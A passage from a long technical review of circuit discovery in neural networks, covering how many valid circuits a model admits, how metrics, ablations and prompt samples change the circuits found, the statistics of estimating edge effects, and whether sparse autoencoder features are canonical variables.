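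When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but usually not to one. It presumably fell because fewer neurons were spare. Neither longer training nor added noise made the explanation unique. They also extended the method to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits. These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which learn far more tasks but are also far wider.

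### Neuron groups in language models

Full enumeration is still possible in a language model if it covers only a few components. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how much of such a group is necessary.

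Yavuz used three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer flips if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar". Across the three models, overwriting all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

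A few neurons were usually enough to flip an answer. The smallest subset that flipped the Lion King answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model, and several other questions took only one. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Such disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the alternative. Disjoint subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases with a higher margin.

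Simple addition may explain most of this, because a subset's effect was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group of 12 contains two separate sets of five. If the margin starts at 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but in the first they look like rival mechanisms. Yavuz likewise concludes that uniqueness depends on the threshold, the margin and the choice of the 12 neurons, so it is not a property of the group alone.

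The link with confidence is tentative. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one of the models, and the questions that were harder to flip may differ from the others in more than their margins. The method for selecting neurons also favoured those with large individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Unlike the circuits in the XOR network, which are sufficient to produce an answer, these subsets are sufficient to change one.

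### Ignorance or plurality

If 85 circuits remain after a complete search, one could say that the identification problem has returned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later position paper by Méloux and others, takes this view. It treats explanations as inferences from runs of a network and argues that, for common kinds of question, the runs do not determine the answer. (The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) On this view, someone who picks one of the 85 circuits is like the biologist who picks the chain X → Y → Z when the reverse chain fits the data equally well. Joshi and colleagues use the philosophical term underdetermination for cases where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well and only further assumptions can decide between them.

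One could also say that nothing about the XOR network is unknown. At most one of the biologist's candidates is right, because the three genes have one true graph, but all 85 circuits compute XOR on their own. Asking which of them is *the* circuit is a bit like asking whether 12 is really 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this to the non-uniqueness of circuits, which it finds persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

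Two explanations that both pass reflect ignorance if they predict different results for some possible run of the network, and plurality if they agree about every run. In the first case, someone can perform a run on which they disagree and see which prediction fails. Patching h1 did this for the two readings of y. In the second case, neither explanation can be wrong about anything the network does. Eberhardt's chain and triangle are a case of ignorance for an experimenter who can set only the observed variables.

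By this standard, the 85 circuits are a case of plurality. The claim that a circuit is sufficient concerns a fully specified set of runs, and enumeration settles it for every candidate. The stronger claim that the network computes XOR *through* one of them is less clear. It seems to imply that the network does not compute XOR through the other 84, and nobody can test that without first defining "through". With a definition, running the network can answer this question too, given enough computing time.

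*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of this. It describes identifiability as a property of the task and the system together, "not of the network alone", and notes that interpretability researchers are better placed than other scientists because they can perform any intervention. It recommends reporting the whole class of explanations that fit instead of an arbitrary member. Someone who thinks the 85 circuits are all equally true would have little reason to object, so part of the dispute is over what "identification" means.

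In the XOR network, a complete search with a complete objective still finds 85 circuits. The argument that only search, choice of objective and compression remain therefore can't be read as meaning that a fixed objective leaves one thing to search for. Which circuits matter depends on the purpose. Any one of them is enough to predict the output on the four inputs, but disabling one is not enough to stop the network from computing XOR, because the rest of the network may contain another circuit that still works.

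### Accepting, tightening or combining the criteria

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses, the simplest of which is to stop expecting a unique explanation. They think this may be acceptable for anyone who wants to predict or control a network, but a problem for anyone who wants to understand it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It recommends judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Its main argument is that scientists describe the same mechanism at different levels and for different aims. That is a good reason to keep both a neuron-level and a layer-level account of a network, but a weaker reason to keep 85 circuits that describe the network at the same level for the same aim.

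In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a circuit found in the language model GPT-2 is one valid realisation of its task among many. After finding one circuit, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the task of completing "John gave a drink to", they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name on every prompt. The two shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

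They also prove that such circuits should exist if the output is roughly a sum of contributions from separate edges. There are too many subsets of edges for all their sums to be far apart. Twenty edges that each contribute between 0 and 1 have over a million subsets, and all the sums lie between 0 and 20, so at least two must be within 0.00002 of each other. A difference this small cannot change the model's answer if that answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

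This proof could also count against plurality. If two circuits agree only because their sums happen to coincide, there is little reason to call them both mechanisms, and a stricter test might eliminate one or both. These circuits passed a lenient test, which required only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one.

Stricter criteria help, but they may still leave more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that interchange interventions discriminate between explanations better than ablation does. Even so, two incompatible explanations can both score highly, and a flexible enough mapping can score well even if the network does not implement the algorithm. For networks with several sufficient pathways, the paper mainly recommends a richer set of interventions. Asking fewer questions cannot narrow the choice when some explanation fits all of them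 perfectly, because every explanation that fits the full set also fits any part of it.

A series of online posts tried combining criteria to compare circuits in a small XOR network. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* tested the two leading circuits, which had already tied on noisy inputs and on inputs outside the normal range, by changing the values of neurons. Changes inside the circuits slightly favoured one of them, while extreme changes outside the circuits disrupted the behaviour that both were supposed to explain.

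The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, patched each circuit as a whole between runs. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Two further scores measured whether the rest of the network could restore the behaviour without the circuit, and whether disturbing the rest of the network disrupted the behaviour. One set of neurons scored higher than all others on both. But there were several ways to keep or remove the edges among those neurons, and they all scored the same.

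Combined tests can also agree on an unhelpful result. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 added up neatly and carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

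### Why the smallest circuit does not settle it

Preferring the smallest circuit often leaves more than one candidate. In the OR gate, A and C form one circuit and B and C form another of the same size. Since A and B play identical roles, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues' networks still had many incompatible circuits after selection for both faithfulness and minimality. Preferring small circuits also doesn't help choose among interpretations of the same circuit. The smallest circuit can depend on the ablation values, as it did in the |x1 − x2| network.

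Even a unique smallest circuit could be a poor guide to how the network works. Chen and colleagues reduced their circuits for the "John gave a drink to" task to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit favours the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts.

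It seems to do so by counting how often each name appears. The circuit keeps an edge into the head's value input, which determines what the head copies, but none into its query or key, which determine which words it attends to. The head therefore has to weight every word equally. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. John appears twice in the prompt and Mary once, so John's score should fall further, leaving Mary with the higher score.

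The full model has other heads that pick out particular names, so the three-edge circuit is at best part of its method. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two cuts accuracy to about 31 per cent, so the edges do matter.

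## Experiments that change the objective, the metric or the sample

Even with a fixed objective, an exhaustive search can return dozens of circuits. Researchers also use different objectives, and several studies have measured how much this matters by keeping the model and the task the same while varying the rest of the procedure. Many use indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes "John gave a drink to" with the sentence's indirect object. In the standard version, each prompt follows one of 15 templates and contains two names, and the right answer is the name that appears only once. The altered prompts fill the same templates with three different names, so they have no right answer.

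### How the test changes the score

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that a circuit found by hand keeps 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the procedure. The original test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over altered prompts. When Miller and colleagues cut individual edges instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score tended to fall when they used values from single altered prompts instead of averages, or when they ablated a head at every position in the sentence instead of only where the circuit did not need it.

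The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50 + 200) / 2, or 125 per cent. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score on the real circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven published studies and found that no two were the same.

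They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over altered prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit tested this way only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name.

This explains a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues' tests of ACDC on two tiny transformers with known circuits. The algorithm succeeded when it set edges to zero but did poorly when it replaced their values with ones from other inputs. One of the transformers computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and one of its edges carries only the position of each character. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are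 the same in every text. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, so ACDC was marked down for leaving it out even when the replacement had no effect. When Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the correct circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

### Seven choices at once

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents that include a description of the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description.

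The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. The seven choices were the method of scoring edges, the ablation, the kind of altered prompt, the evaluation metric, the threshold that sets a circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

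The plan contained 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

The median Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 per cent. The mean was 14 per cent, about 45 times what two random circuits of the median size would share. Only 1 per cent of pairs overlapped by more than 80 per cent. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs, out of a possible maximum of about 89 per cent with nine statements.

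Mahale then looked only at pairs that agreed on one of the choices:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs whose statements differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric helps most, but no single agreement comes close to solving the problem. The seed may matter even though agreeing on it has little effect. Two analysts with the same seed can still differ in the other six choices, and those differences may be enough on their own to change the statement.

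Circuit size has a larger effect than any of the seven choices. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of edges, 27.5 per cent produced different statements, or 27.1 per cent when the statements mentioned only the layers. For random circuits matched for size, the figures were 42.3 and 38.2 per cent respectively, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model. The rate varied widely with size. Between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs differed at each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, but circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always produced the same statement.

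The two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" (41.1 per cent of specifications) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5 per cent). They describe circuits of very different sizes, although Mahale calls them contradictory. About two thirds of the circuits labelled "early layers, distributed" have 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the whole graph, and a sparse circuit near the output could lie entirely inside one of them.

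Mahale tested whether the circuits do the same thing despite looking different by recording which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different words.

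This conclusion is less secure than the others. A third of the specifications selected circuits of only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right on about 51 per cent of prompts. A circuit that fails on about half the prompts is poor evidence that the model has a separate mechanism, because the search may just have gone wrong. The largest circuits were right on about 95 per cent of prompts, and for them a kappa near zero means only that their few errors fell on different prompts.

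The study is also limited to one author, one model and one task, and all the options come from one software library. The threshold discarded circuits unevenly. Almost every specification produced a circuit when the metric measured the damage from removing it, but 78 per cent produced none when the metric measured how well the circuit works alone. The removal metric therefore supplied 52 per cent of the results instead of the planned 25. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

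### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about mechanisms. In its main task, copying, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The study divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition that follows the words' natural frequencies. It ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Within each model, the algorithm, ablation and threshold stayed the same.

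Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits found with different samples from the same band. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.37 to 0.76 between bands and 0.39 to 0.80 within a band, and the two figures differed by 0.03 or less in every model. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

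The study then tested whether the differences matter by adding the edges that ACDC had found for only one band to the edges that appeared in all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band they came from, whereas edges specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In models above 70 million parameters, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy lost by keeping only the edges common to all five.

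The study also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. It copied the full model's internal state, at the point where the model makes its prediction, from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

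To test whether its procedure could distinguish two mechanisms, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. Under one rule the model copied a word from the prompt, and under the other it gave an answer memorised in training. Ablation confirmed that in six of these transformers the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them. A shorter replication on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject) again found different circuits that transferred broadly between bands.

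The study also reports that pairs of circuits, with average accuracies of about 88 to 96 per cent, were right or wrong together on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. This is weak evidence for one mechanism because the agreement is close to chance, as it was for Mahale. If their errors were independent, two circuits that are each right 88 per cent of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 per cent, of examples, and two that are each right 96 per cent of the time would agree on 92 per cent. The case for one mechanism therefore depends on the transfer tests and on copying internal states.

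### Why the two studies disagree

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies the words in the prompt and keeps the metric fixed, whereas Mahale varies the metric. One metric selects the components whose removal does the most damage, and another selects components that can do the task alone. In the OR gate, both A and B must be removed to switch C off, but either one alone can keep it on. Two analysts using different metrics could therefore report different components and both be right.

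The circuits also differ in quality. In models of at least 160 million parameters, every circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, whereas many of Mahale's were right about half the time. The search methods may be partly responsible, since Mahale used methods from the attribution patching family. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested one of these, EAP-IG, at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, the circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy in the larger models. EAP-IG chose edges that scored well individually but often did not connect into a working circuit.

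Other evidence suggests that a fixed procedure gives fairly consistent results. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, ran EAP-IG with three random seeds on twelve combinations of model and task. The components selected with different seeds had an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92. The circuits' scores still depended on the test. All twelve scored at least 0.91 on a patching test, but they scored between 0.24 and 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

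The two studies would conflict directly if several circuits from Mahale's grid all performed the task well but failed the transfer tests. Nobody seems to have run those tests on them. The existing results support only the conclusions that circuits for the same objective can differ in their edges and still work in the same way, and that circuits for different objectives need not explain the same thing.

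### Every average effect is an estimate

Researchers can't run a model on every prompt, so they estimate an edge's average effect from a sample. To measure how much these effects vary, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026, first released in October 2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt they tested. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

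Averaging reduces this variation quickly. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give the average to within about 5 per cent (one standard error), and if it equals the mean, to within about 10 per cent. Most of the problem arises when a search uses the averages to select a circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and if a rule keeps the top 200, many edges near the cutoff may have almost the same score, so a tiny error in the scores can change which ones it keeps.

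Méloux and colleagues measured how the choice of sample affects circuits by drawing 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and repeating the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

Some of the instability arises because the circuits were small and inaccurate. On average, the circuits from these resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44 per cent of inputs. In one comparison, which used indirect object identification in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Swapping one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the suggested standard.

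Méloux and colleagues also changed settings while keeping the data the same. They started from a 28-edge circuit in the same Llama model for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". When they took ablation values from altered prompts instead of averages, the resulting circuit had an overlap of 0.57 with the original. When they also combined scores across prompts by median instead of sum, the overlap fell to 0.09. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of inputs, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any one circuit.

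Whether unstable edges matter depends on how the circuit is used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to build steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For the two behaviours tested, circuits found from two different samples of examples had edge overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77. The resulting steering vectors were still nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, and changed the behaviour by similar amounts. Swapping a few edges hardly affects the vectors because they average over many parts of the circuit.

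### Three kinds of variation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three sources of variation: resampling prompts, rewording them, and scoring them one at a time.

Wu and colleagues reduced the variation from resampling by improving the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies a value's total change by an average slope, which can mislead when the value changes unevenly along the path between two inputs. Suppose the value jumps from 0 to 2 near the start of the path and then stays there, and the output rises only with the part above 1. The true effect is 1, but the slope is 1 for almost the whole path, so EAP-IG reports nearly 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change during that step, which gives the right answer here. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.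 Some of the instability therefore came from error in the calculation, which a better method can remove.

Rewording the prompts is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks. Méloux and colleagues had found that rephrasing had a fairly small effect, with an average overlap of 0.80, perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If Wu and colleagues are right, a circuit averaged over templates may describe a mixture of several mechanisms. They add that the number of possible templates is unlimited, so nobody can find a circuit that covers them all. Sampling more prompts from the same 15 templates would not show how the model handles a new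 template.

The third kind of variation is largely an artefact. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts on which the circuit for indirect object identification scored tens of thousands of per cent. Wu and colleagues show that such extreme scores tend to occur where the full model gives the two answers nearly equal logits. If the difference between the answers' logits is 0.01 in the full model and 1.01 in the circuit, the score is 10,100 per cent, although the two differences are only 1 logit apart. Such a score reveals little about the circuit, and it makes averaging percentages risky.

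### How many runs are enough

Once a researcher has settled on a metric and a population of prompts, the sampling error is easy to bound. The bound that Asiaee uses for scores between 0 and 1 is Hoeffding's inequality. It gives the number of independent runs that puts the estimate within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The numerator is ln(40), about 3.689, and the denominator is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, so n must be at least 737.8, which rounds up to the 738 runs mentioned earlier. Narrowing the half-width to 0.01 requires 25 times as many runs, about 18,400. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

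The formula holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every run and stops when it looks good has many chances to be misled. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent risk of error among all possible stopping points, with a smaller share for each later one. The bound then holds however often the researcher checks the result, but reaching a half-width of 0.05 takes about 4,200 runs instead of 738.

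A more sophisticated method needs fewer runs when scores vary little. It tests a proposed value for the average with an imaginary gambler, who bets against the value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the researcher can reject any value against which the gambler does that well. This method took 102 runs to establish that a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification recovers at least 90 per cent of the behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

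This precision applies only to the stated question. Asiaee's test copies the circuit's values from normal prompts into altered ones and caps recovery at 100 per cent. By this measure, even a three-head circuit recovers 96 per cent. That figure is not comparable with the hand-made circuit's 87 per cent, which was measured by ablating everything outside the circuit. Asiaee says that the method solves estimation but not identification.

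Comparing many edges is much more expensive than testing one circuit. To estimate all 32,491 edge effects in GPT-2 small to within 0.05 at once, a researcher can divide the 5 per cent risk equally among them. If each effect has a score between 0 and 1, the formula then requires 2,816 prompts, less than four times as many as for one edge. But most single edges probably have effects far smaller than 0.05, so this would not be enough to rank them. Estimating them all to within 0.001 would take about 7 million prompts, with a separate patched run for every edge on each prompt. (Methods that adapt to low variance would need fewer.)

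Thresholds create a similar difficulty. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit's size as the smallest number of attention heads that can carry the answer from one prompt into another with a success rate above a chosen threshold. They prove that the number of runs needed to certify a claim such as "three heads are enough" grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a set that succeeds 91 per cent of the time takes roughly 81 times as many runs to certify as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Even so, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

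### Choice or estimation

Such a disagreement comes from estimation if it would disappear once both analysts had unlimited prompts from the same stated population. Much of the variation between resampled circuits is of this kind, including the differences between circuits from the same band in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. With unlimited prompts and the same deterministic procedure, both analysts would get the same circuit, but it could still be fairly arbitrary. An edge might be included because its average effect was 0.0101, while another was left out because its effect was 0.0100.

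Errors from gradient approximations would remain even with unlimited prompts, but exact patching would remove them. They are calculation errors, and they matter mainly because exact patching is slow.

Disagreements about the metric, the ablation values, the size threshold and the range of templates would remain even with unlimited prompts and exact patching. Six of Mahale's seven choices are at least partly of this kind, although the edge-scoring method also introduces approximation error. Only the seed is purely a matter of sampling. The extreme scores on single prompts also come from choosing to divide by a number that can be close to zero.

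An experimenter's choice can change a result by far more than the sampling error. Asiaee compressed a layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the compressed network responded to interventions as the original did. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks agreed 98 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, they agreed 56 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of under 5 percentage points.

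## Whether the right variables are known as well as the graph

Two researchers can agree on the metric, the inputs and every ablation value, and still disagree about what the parts of a circuit should be. The code of GPT-2 small defines attention heads and MLPs, but people who explain the model talk about concepts the code doesn't define, such as "the name that came first" or "a number above 17". Someone can therefore accept that the computation graph is known but object that it contains the wrong variables. Researchers have to infer the right ones, and may infer them wrongly. They can easily put a hidden common cause back into the graph, but they can't add a concept until they know how to calculate it.

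This is probably the strongest objection to the argument that circuit discovery has no identification problem.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons make poor variables because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (one for each number in the layer). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which each feature has a direction in activation space and the layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value.

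One number can hold two features. Let h = f1 − f2, where neither feature is negative. If f1 is 3 and f2 is 0, then h is 3, and ReLU(h) recovers f1. If f2 is 3 and f1 is 0, then h is −3, and ReLU(−h) recovers f2. If both are 3, h is 0 and both are lost, so the scheme works only when the features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become rarer, ReLU readouts recover nearly all of their variation, while a linear readout always misses at least half of it. Whether a layer contains a feature therefore depends partly on which kinds of readout are allowed.

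Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers estimate one, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network trained on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of values called latents, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

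loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty on active latents

The researcher chooses λ and the number of latents (the dictionary size). People then name a latent after reading texts on which it is active, and some build circuits from latents instead of heads.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such latents are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break into simpler parts. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 (43 per cent) had no match in the dictionary of 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

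People often summarise this result by saying that about a third of the larger dictionary's features are missing from the smaller one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier forum post by Bussmann and Leask, gives the figure as 35 per cent in its introduction, but its counts for this pair also come to 43 per cent. Bussmann and Leask call the cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. To check it, they added the larger dictionary's latents to the smaller one, one at a time. This reduced the reconstruction error for 628 of the 657 unmatched latents, but for only 281 of the 879 matched ones.

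Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but larger ones could still be gradually filling in a single true list of features. The evidence that latents can be broken into simpler parts is harder to reconcile with such a list. Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, can do so with one. The penalty on active latents favours the larger dictionary, even though it adds no information.

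Something similar seems to happen in practice. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the learned directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

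These results do not make the latents arbitrary. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of the latents matched. Arbitrary rotations would hardly ever agree so well, which counts against Lin and Liu's claim that without a canonical basis the decomposition is "arbitrary up to rotation". Much of the difference between dictionaries is in how finely they divide things up. The researcher controls this, so it is part of choosing the objective. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical features exist.

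Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the autoencoder's directions.

### Setting a variable that is made of other variables

Suppose a researcher does settle on a concept and a way to measure it. There may still be several ways to set it, with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe this problem with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it:

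| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

In the population they assume, about 48 per cent of people have heart disease. A diet that sets total cholesterol to medium could cut the risk to 10 per cent or raise it to 80 per cent, depending on which kind of cholesterol it changes. A randomised trial of one diet would produce one of these figures, but it would not show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce the other.

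The problem also affects causal discovery. Spirtes and Scheines take four measured variables (total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases) and ask what an algorithm could reliably infer about each variable's effect on each of the others. The algorithm answers six of the twelve questions if it assumes that every manipulation is unambiguous, but only two if it allows for ambiguity. One answer it no longer gives is that changing total cholesterol has no effect on a disease that HDL causes. That would be wrong for any diet that works through HDL, since high HDL raises the rate of that disease from 20 to 90 per cent.

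Ambiguity is harmless when every way of setting the variable has the same effect. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, it would not matter which kind of cholesterol the diet changed. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate, and point out that a manipulation can have a determinate effect on one variable but not on another.

Concepts in a network can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that h1 + h2 tracks how positive a film review is, and that a later layer computes y = h1 − h2. One can set the sum to 2 by making the two neurons (2, 0), which gives y = 2, or (0, 2), which gives y = −2. Researchers usually avoid the ambiguity by convention. In subspace patching, they change the activation along one direction and leave everything perpendicular to it alone:

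patched activation = a + (p′ − p)v

Here a is the original activation, v is a unit vector, and p and p′ are the components along v of the activations in the original run and the other run.

The result of this convention depends on the units in which the network stores its numbers. Starting from (1, 0), the smallest change that raises the sum to 3 gives (2, 1), so y = 1. If the network stored h1 at twice its size and the next layer halved it, every output would be the same. But the smallest change would give (1.4, 1.6) in the original units, so y = −0.2. A researcher who knows the graph can calculate both results exactly, but the graph does not determine which of them is the effect of making the review more positive.

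Spirtes and Scheines suggest that the most informative answer to an ambiguous question is the whole range of possible effects. A researcher with a network has an advantage over a doctor here, because the researcher can set the concept in many different ways on the same input and see how much the results vary.

### The dispute over patching directions

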